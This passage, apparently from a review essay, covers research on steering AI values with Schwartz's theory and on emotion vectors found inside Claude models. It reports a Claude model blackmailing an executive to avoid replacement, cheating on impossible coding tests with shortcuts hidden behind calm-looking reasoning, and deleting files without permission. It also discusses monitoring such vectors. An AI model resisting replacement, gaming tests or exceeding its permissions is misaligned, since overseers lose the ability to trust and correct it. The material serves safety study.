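Taken literally, this can't be less than 1, because each of the ten values correlates perfectly with itself. Chen and Shen report taxes of 0.09 to 0.15 for prompting, so they presumably left out those ten correlations. A tax of 0.12 would then correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values. The change in the target value varied far more, from 0.83 in the intended direction to 0.18 in the wrong one.

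Chen and Shen also trained a small Qwen model to care less about power. Training it to prefer some answers over others produced a gain of up to 0.125, with a tax of 0.131. Training it to imitate example answers produced a gain of at most 0.029, with a tax of 0.112. According to the paper's text, imitation produced the higher gains, but these figures show the reverse.

### Whether the circle carries over

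If models' values were structured like human values, strengthening one value should also strengthen its neighbours on Schwartz's circle and weaken its opposites, so a developer could use the circle to predict side effects. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they targeted pairs of values. The effects of similar values roughly added up, while opposed values traded off. But their prompts asked the models to imitate people, so the models may have reproduced what they had learned about human values.

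Chen and Shen conclude that their taxes recover the circle, because conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on it, often had the highest taxes. This doesn't really test the theory, because the circle predicts whether two values rise together or move in opposite directions, and the tax removes that difference by squaring each correlation. They also found that strong links often joined values far apart on the circle, which would fit the theory only if those links were mostly negative.

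Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Schwartz's questionnaire and then dilemmas that set two values against each other. Compared with the questionnaire, tradition gained 0.78 points of relative priority on a six-point scale in the dilemmas, while its neighbour conformity lost 0.99. Benevolence gained 0.64, while its neighbour universalism lost 0.53. Under time pressure, security and conformity rose but tradition fell. Zhang and colleagues didn't design the study to test Schwartz's circle, and changing the question isn't the same as training a value, but the results suggest that neighbouring values may not move together.

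*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest circle in models' internal representations. It built vectors for the ten values much as others had built persona vectors, with one set from ordinary replies and another from replies to prompts that told the model to prioritise a value. The component common to both sets formed a rough circle, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for Schwartz's four broad groups, but the differences between the sets did not.

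This is good evidence that models represent the ten values as related in the way Schwartz described, but weaker evidence about motivation, because texts about kindness to friends and kindness to strangers resemble each other regardless of the model's motivation. A stronger test would be to train a model towards each value in turn and check whether the changes in its choices depend on how far apart the values are on the circle.

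### Prompted and trained values

Han and colleagues mainly asked whether a value that a model expresses by default, as a result of training, works in the same way as one requested in a prompt, and found that it partly does. On a six-point questionnaire, adding the default vector increased the model's expression of the value by an average of 1.74 points, and adding the prompted vector increased it by 2.21. When the researchers removed each vector's overlap with the other, the default vector's effect fell to 0.47, but the prompted vector's fell only to 1.62.

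The part found only in prompted values seems to involve following instructions in general. Adding it made a model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, a task that has little to do with values. The part found only in default values produced more varied wording and responded to a wider range of situations.

Developers often try out a value with a prompt because doing so takes little effort. These results suggest that such a trial may partly measure obedience, so it is a limited guide to how a model will behave when it has learned the same value in training and acts without an instruction. The vectors affected behavior as well as questionnaire answers. In a set of text-based games, adding the power vector increased power-seeking and rule violations, and adding the benevolence vector reduced both.

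### Do models have values at all?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) that LLMs do have values. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 versions with different social and economic backgrounds. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people. The models' answers clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, while people were on average 0.53 from each other.

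Zhang, Chen and colleagues define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that appears in its judgements across many contexts. The clustering fits this definition. Their evidence that a model's answers vary around a fixed position is less relevant, because a model can make consistent errors without valuing anything, and the task only required GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to guess which emoji belonged with a tweet.

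It is also doubtful that the scores measure Schwartz's values. The World Values Survey wasn't designed to measure them, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted for or against each value. Their method ranks power second among people worldwide, whereas Schwartz and Anat Bardi found in 2001 that people in most countries put it near the bottom. It also puts achievement among GPT-4o's top three values, although GPT-4o and other models gave achievement a low priority on Schwartz's own questionnaire.

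The same paper's "prescription" predicts which method, from a prompt to full retraining, can change each value with the fewest resources. On new data it was right in 14 of 20 cases. But a prompt was the correct answer in 17 of the 20, so always recommending a prompt would have been right more often.

### Stated values and actual choices

Even a good questionnaire measures only a model's stated values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) compared ten models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit, each with four possible actions that served different values. The correlation between stated and chosen values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people. With only ten values to correlate, that difference is too small to mean much, so the models may be no more inconsistent than people.

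The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between any two. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this human variation is probably noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions. The average person's choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. Perhaps people and models both mostly chose the most sensible advice, which served benevolence more often than, say, hedonism. In that case the choices are weaker evidence about values than Huang and colleagues assume.

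In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) let the models write their own advice. GPT-4o first stated which of the ten values it should encourage in each of 4,941 situations, then replied to the person. The F1 score for agreement between the stated values and the replies was 0.45, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Asking GPT-4o to reason first lowered the score to 0.42. Reasoning also lowered agreement in two of the three other models they tested, but raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

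This measure probably exaggerates the gap, because it treats leaving a value out as a mismatch even when the model doesn't act against that value. For example, a model may say it should encourage both security and self-direction, then mention only security in its short reply. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't fix the problem just by asking a model to think about its values. *STONIC* (2026) makes a related distinction between recognising a value and preferring it. The models in Huang's experiment were good at recognition, and four of them picked the action that served a named value 89 per cent of the time.

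### What the designer still has to choose

Schwartz's theory contributes more to a motivational specification than a list of emotions or traits does, because it identifies which aims are likely to conflict. It doesn't determine how much of one aim is worth giving up for another. Suppose an 80-year-old man who has had a fall asks an assistant whether to move into a care home. Moving would add 0.8 to his security and take 0.6 from his self-direction. Staying at home with an alarm would add 0.3 to his security and 0.5 to his self-direction. If security counts w times as much as self-direction, the assistant should recommend the care home only when

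0.8w − 0.6 > 0.3w + 0.5,

which requires w to be above 2.2. The circle correctly warns that the two values conflict here but contains no value for w. The distance formula seems to avoid the question, but it does so by giving every value the same weight. Kim and colleagues' strengths don't help either. They fitted each value separately, so 5 points of security and 5 points of self-direction have no common unit.

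A larger problem is that the circle describes what people want, which isn't necessarily what a machine ought to pursue. It includes power and hedonism because people seek status and pleasure. An assistant may need to understand that a user wants a promotion, but it shouldn't want control over people and resources for itself. Sarma and Hay's proposal for mammalian values had the same ambiguity. The scheme also doesn't prevent anyone from choosing power as the target. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as supreme, that value became the top priority in all 20 trials, including those for power and hedonism.

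Pluralists, who want AI systems to serve people with different values, can use Schwartz's ten values to describe people's priorities without endorsing them. Yao and colleagues suggest that the target priorities could come from experts, national surveys or individual users. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes them from individual users and uses Schwartz's circle to represent the trade-offs in each user's profile, though it notes that any sufficiently well-defined taxonomy would work. Kim and colleagues used value profiles to predict the opinions of American demographic groups, which raised one model's accuracy from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent. The gain was modest, but the method did not require them to claim that the groups' values were right.

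The reply works better for individual users than for whole countries. If half a country strongly supports tradition and the other half strongly opposes it, the average is a neutral position that nobody holds. The reply also doesn't settle what the assistant should do when acting on a user's values would harm someone else, so a developer would still need limits that apply to every profile.

Schwartz's basic values aren't an entirely neutral way to describe a training target, because a trait without its own score is hard to specify. Schwartz counts honesty as part of benevolence, along with loyalty and forgiveness. An assistant that lies to protect its user's friend is loyal but dishonest, and a single score for benevolence can't show both. A developer could use the 58 specific values instead, which would separate honesty from loyalty but require setting 58 weights.

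## Emotion concepts found inside Claude

Most of the designs so far began with a psychologist's list that somebody wrote into a program, a prompt or a training target. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model into which nobody had deliberately built emotions. The researchers work at Anthropic, the AI company that made the model. They looked for emotion concepts in its internal activity and then tested whether those concepts affected what it did.

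Sofroniew and colleagues had a reason to expect emotion concepts inside Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human writing. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's anger will predict the letter better. Later training teaches the model to write the part of a helpful assistant, but developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation. The researchers suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

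### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, and this produced about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word). For each emotion, they averaged this activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

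What remains may still include features that have nothing to do with emotion. To remove some of these, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which it varied, and subtracted each vector's overlap with them. For one such direction p, with a length of 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · p)p.

Suppose the activity consisted of two numbers, which average (5, 6) in the "desperate" stories and (2, 2) across all emotions. The difference is (3, 4). If neutral texts differ only in the second number, perhaps because it tracks the amount of dialogue, then p is (0, 1) and the corrected vector is (3, 0). Researchers can measure how strongly any new text activates "desperate" by how far the model's activity extends in the direction of this vector.

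The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional language. When the researchers raised only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was still more active than at a safe dose, so it wasn't just reflecting the user's mood.

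But the researchers supplied the list of emotions. They acknowledge that the same method would produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, so finding 171 emotion vectors doesn't show that Claude has 171 emotions. It also doesn't show whether Plutchik's eight or Ekman's six are the right basic emotions. The results on how the vectors relate to one another and what they cause are more informative.

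### Russell's map again

Two dimensions accounted for much of the variation among the vectors. The first explained 26 per cent of the variance. It ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second explained 15 per cent and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The comparison covered the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study. The model had therefore learned something like Russell's map, although 59 per cent of the variance lay outside these two dimensions.

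Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because much simpler representations of words might have the same structure. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested a closely related possibility with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order. Anthropic's stories weren't public, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, generated with the same prompt for another replication.

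The averaged vectors identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Even vectors for the 12 emotion words alone, made without any stories, were right for 28 to 33 per cent. Banning the word "desperate" evidently doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested will still contain many related words.

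The map is therefore weak evidence about motivation, much like the word ratings behind Plutchik's wheel. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison doesn't apply to the painkiller prompts, whose wording hardly changes, or to steering.

### Two open models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the same map in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models using both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation they found at any layer, where a layer is one stage of the model's processing. The figures for Claude come from a single layer.

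| Model | Source of stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence replicated well, though choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers slightly inflates the open models' results. Arousal replicated poorly. It was much weaker than in Claude and depended on which model had written the stories, perhaps because Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. The models also represented valence at different layers. In Apertus the correlation was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma it peaked early and, with Apertus's stories, had fallen almost to zero two layers after its last high point. A developer who chose a layer based on one model might therefore find no valence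 signal there in the other.

van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so they replicated the part of the research that word associations explain best and left the causal claims untested. Those claims may not carry over automatically. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* made a vector for a style of moral reasoning in the same way. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that it changed moral judgements as expected in one small model but had no effect on the same test in another.

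### Steering preferences

To find out whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

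The researchers then added a vector while the model read half of the activities and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula,

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where A and B are the two scores. An activity that used to win half the time against an equal rival would win about 77 per cent of the time after the "blissful" steering and 15 per cent after the "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector's original relationship to preference. Vectors that accompanied a preference therefore usually helped to produce it too.

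This is good causal evidence, but the intervention was large, at half the typical strength of the model's activity. The listed activities also ranged from obviously pleasant to obviously repugnant, so valence was likely to dominate. Anthropic later reported a broader test in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Four Claude models chose among 3,600 tasks, mostly realistic requests, and could complete the one they preferred.

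In that test, arousal correlated with preference at 0.35 to 0.43 in all four models, while the correlation for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The emotions associated with preferred tasks included "alarmed" and "enraged" as well as "ecstatic". Anthropic suggests that the models favoured tasks involving challenging problems or people in difficulty. If so, a developer who expected a model to prefer tasks that activated pleasant emotions would often mispredict its preferences in ordinary work.

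### Blackmail and impossible tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes two tests of misconduct. In one, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from its emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios, though the released version rarely does so.

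The "desperate" vector became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It rose again when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when it went back to routine emails. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers increased "desperate" while suppressing "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. If both vectors changed at once, the 72 per cent doesn't measure the effect of desperation alone. Anthropic's account describes separate effects for the two vectors but doesn't give the rates under steering.

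Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate increase produced more blackmail. At high levels, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage but was no better for the executive. An experiment that tested only strong anger might therefore conclude that anger has little effect on blackmail, or even prevents it. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because the model hesitated less.

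The other test used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general solution could. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the numbers in the tests, and fell once the shortcut passed. Steering towards "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

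When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more often and filled its reasoning with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes methodical and showed no sign of distress. A supervisor who read only the reasoning might stop the model in the first case and trust it in the second. Here the internal measurement provides information that the text doesn't, whereas a camera that looks for scowls detects only the outward sign.

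Steering lets researchers choose among many states, which is an advantage over Panksepp's brain stimulation. Because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, it's unlikely that just any disturbance would have done the same. But steering doesn't show how the network turns desperation into a decision to cheat, or how much of the original 22 per cent blackmail rate was due to desperation. To test the latter directly, researchers could remove only the naturally occurring "desperate" activity and count the remaining cases of blackmail.

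### Emotions without a lasting mood

The vectors are mostly local, representing the emotion most relevant to the current or next few words. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief, and afterwards they may return to representing the assistant's reactions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that amounted to a mood belonging to the assistant.

The model does represent the emotion of its reply separately from the user's feelings. In eight test conversations, the vectors' readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their readings just before the reply. The later readings predicted the reply's emotional content much better than the earlier ones did (0.87 against 0.59). The reading for "loving" rose just before the reply in all eight conversations, even when the user had complained that the last answer was useless.

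Earlier context can still affect which emotion concepts are active. In one pair of prompts, a user says that a marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then plans a party for its tenth anniversary. The words about the party are identical, but the "happy" concept is less active in the model's later layers when the marriage is going badly. The model can use the earlier words each time it processes a new one, so it doesn't have to store a mood in between.

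A builder can set how quickly the delivery robot's variable F fades by choosing the fixed share of its level that it keeps from one second to the next, but Claude has no obvious equivalent setting for desperation. How long the desperation lasts depends on what is in the conversation and which parts the model attends to, so deleting an account of ten failed attempts might also remove the desperation.

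### Peaceful and destructive

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using emotion vectors to study both safety and the model's possible welfare. One investigation concerned destructive actions in programming sessions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut off real sessions just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue them.

Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model pause to think less often and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Sessions without steering showed the same pattern, with more activity in the pleasant vectors shortly before a destructive action. Anthropic had not quite expected this. The results suggest that pleasant states push the model to act, while unpleasant ones make it pause and consider the risks.

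These results don't strictly contradict those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the models, tests and vectors were different. But a developer who had concluded from the blackmail test that serenity makes a model safer could have made this one more dangerous by increasing its serenity. The helpful state seems to depend on the situation. Calm may help when a model is under pressure to cheat, but some nervousness may be needed when it is about to overwrite a database.

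The vectors also changed during long runs of failure. In one session, a tool kept returning nothing. "Frustrated" peaked early, and "desperate" built up over 847 attempts as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. Towards the end, "sorry" rose as the model repeatedly drafted an apology. The model had also written "This is getting desperate" in a code comment, so part of the later activity may simply reflect text already in its context. Removing such remarks from the record and measuring again would help separate their effect from that of the failures.

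In the welfare assessment, the vectors agreed only moderately with the model's language. Anthropic asked 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and had another model rate the emotions in the answers. The correlations between these ratings and the internal measurements ranged from 0.18 for "calm" to 0.46 for valence. Anthropic doesn't treat the measurements as evidence for or against subjective experience.

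*Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a forum post about a different Claude model, warns that relying on self-reports and emotion representations may lead a developer to optimise those measures. A model that loses reward whenever the "desperate" vector is active might learn to cheat without activating it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and repair badly framed training tasks. This seems safer because it changes the task rather than rewarding the model for showing fewer signs of negative emotion.

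### Word meanings or emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors do not qualify as functional emotions. They point out that human brain activity varies widely among instances of the same emotion, so they think a single consistent vector for fear looks more like the learned meaning of a word than like an emotion.

But the consistency comes partly from the method. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging 1,200 brain scans of frightened people would also produce a single pattern, however much the scans differed. The vector shows that the cases have something in common, but they could still differ widely. A better comparison would measure how far individual cases depart from the average and test whether a fear vector made only from stories about work also identifies fear in stories about illness.

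The steering results also show that the vectors do more than label a situation, since changing them changes what the model does. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that predicts text would naturally use the meaning of "desperate" to predict what a desperate character does next. The distinction may matter less to a safety engineer than to a psychologist, because when a model controls a computer, the text it predicts can be a command that deletes somebody's files.

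A stronger objection from Goldenberg and Gross is that emotions change how people process information, while Claude's vectors only alter its output. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. In their view, each pass through Claude's network has a fixed structure, so the vectors affect its output as any other feature of the context would.

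The experiments on Mythos Preview partly address this objection. Steering changed how often the model stopped to deliberate before acting, so it affected how the model used its processing as well as what it wrote. A model with a fixed structure can also narrow its attention, because the weight it gives to each earlier word depends on the text. Researchers could steer with "afraid" and measure whether those weights concentrate on the threat, and for how long. Until somebody finds such an effect, Goldenberg and Gross are right that the evidence for a broad and lasting reorganisation is thin.

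### Episodes and character

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the vectors have causal effects but follows Aristotle in distinguishing passing emotions from character, the stable dispositions that make a person brave or cowardly. Two people may return a lost wallet, one gladly and the other only after a struggle with temptation. Their characters differ, and the second may behave worse when nobody is watching.

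According to Zare, character requires stakes for the system itself, a continuing history, and an integrated sense of self that connects that history to its values. A description of a low battery doesn't create stakes, because a model can ignore or contradict it, whereas a robot with an empty battery stops no matter what it has written about its charge. Similarly, a stored record of past conversations isn't enough for a continuing history if the model only reads it and the past events don't change how it evaluates new ones.

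The finding that emotion vectors are local supports Zare's point about history. Claude can represent gratitude towards a user in one conversation without acquiring any lasting commitment to that user. The evidence on stakes is less clear. Anthropic observed that the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could process in a coding session. The budget is a real limit on what the model can do, although the model may learn of it only through text.

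Claude also has some stable tendencies. Training it as an assistant made the concepts "gloomy", "broody" and "reflective" more active, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Such tendencies can recur across many separate conversations, so they look something like dispositions. But they come mainly from training and don't change in an ordinary conversation, whereas Aristotle's brave person becomes braver by facing danger.

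Zare concedes that an architecture could meet all three requirements and still have indefensible aims. Giving a machine something to lose might even make it resist being switched off. Aristotle judged emotions by whether they suit the situation, and that standard is the most useful part of the argument for a builder. The vectors measure how strongly a model represents fear or calm, but not how much fear or calm the situation calls for. The results for "calm" and "peaceful" show why that standard matters.

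### Whether "desperate" is the right name

*When emotion descriptors fail AI native functions of emotion*, a forum essay, argues that human labels can mislead people about what the vectors do. In people, desperation often impairs reasoning. The essay compares two of Anthropic's blackmail transcripts, one with the "desperate" vector increased and the other with the "calm" vector reduced. The "desperate" transcript is 781 words long and fairly orderly, and the model sends its threat with four minutes to spare. The other is 1,431 words long, many of them about the model's impending death, and the model sends its threat with only three minutes left.

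The essay concludes that "desperate" may really be a process for pursuing a goal under severe constraints, and suggests calling it *protenus*, from the Latin for "forward". It also proposes that "calm" limits extreme reactions and that "nervous" checks an action against the model's training.

Two transcripts are very little evidence, and desperate people can also be methodical, as when an accountant facing ruin carefully falsifies the books. The new name would also hide the fact that the same vector responds when the model reads about a desperate person. Even so, Anthropic's finding that the "desperate" vector can increase cheating without any visible emotion supports the essay's warning. An engineer who watched for panic because of the name could miss cases where the model cheats calmly.

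McDermott's remedy of replacing a suggestive name with a neutral code works well as a check here. Suppose the "desperate" vector were called G0034 and described only as a vector that rises when people in a text run out of options or the model's own attempts fail, and that increases blackmail and cheating. Many readers would guess "desperation", so the name is much better supported than "fear" was for the delivery robot. "Peaceful" is less well supported, because few people would guess it for a vector that makes a model more likely to delete files without permission.

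### Emotion words as controls and as aims

Human emotion words probably identify causes of behaviour in Claude because Claude learned from human writing. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a delivery robot that has learned only from its sensors and a reward for punctuality. The robot might develop an internal state that makes it avoid dogs, but nothing in its training would lead it to group dogs with lawsuits and bad news from a doctor, as the English word "fear" does. The psychological categories that suit a machine may therefore depend heavily on what it has learned from.

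Another method starts from the model's own activity rather than from stories about named emotions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into recurring features, which researchers then interpret and name. One feature seemed to represent guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing. It became active when the model had been asked to delete some files, found that it had no tool for deleting them, and planned to empty them instead. Human categories still guided the search, because Anthropic mostly selected features that matched concepts it had listed in advance, such as deception and distress. It added others that it noticed while reading transcripts.

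Since the vectors originate in the first stage of training, Anthropic suggests choosing text for that stage with more examples of resilience and composure under pressure. In principle, this could change both what triggers desperation and how the model responds to it. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test the idea, and the results for "peaceful" suggest that developers should check how composure affects a model's caution.

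Monitoring is a more immediate use. The "desperate" vector became active before both blackmail and cheating on tests, so tracking it might catch misconduct that nobody thought to put on a list of forbidden actions. Tracking it would also produce false alarms, because the vector responds to other people's desperation. An assistant that helps people facing eviction might trigger alarms all day. An alarm could therefore prompt a closer look at what the model is doing, but it wouldn't justify shutting the model down automatically.

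Adjusting the vectors directly is riskier. A developer has to choose the strength as well as the emotion, since anger had different effects at different levels. Suppressing "desperate" might also make the model worse at recognising a user in serious trouble. None of the experiments provides a rule for how much calm to add in an untested situation.

Using the vectors to define what a model should want would be harder still. In the programming tests, the desperation vector increased cheating because the model was already trying to pass. That aim came from the task and the model's training, and the vector affected how the model pursued it, much as Dörner's modulators do. A developer could instead make an emotion the aim by rewarding the model for keeping the "blissful" vector active. But the vectors respond to any character's emotions, so the model could earn that reward by ignoring the user's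 request and writing a story about somebody blissful.
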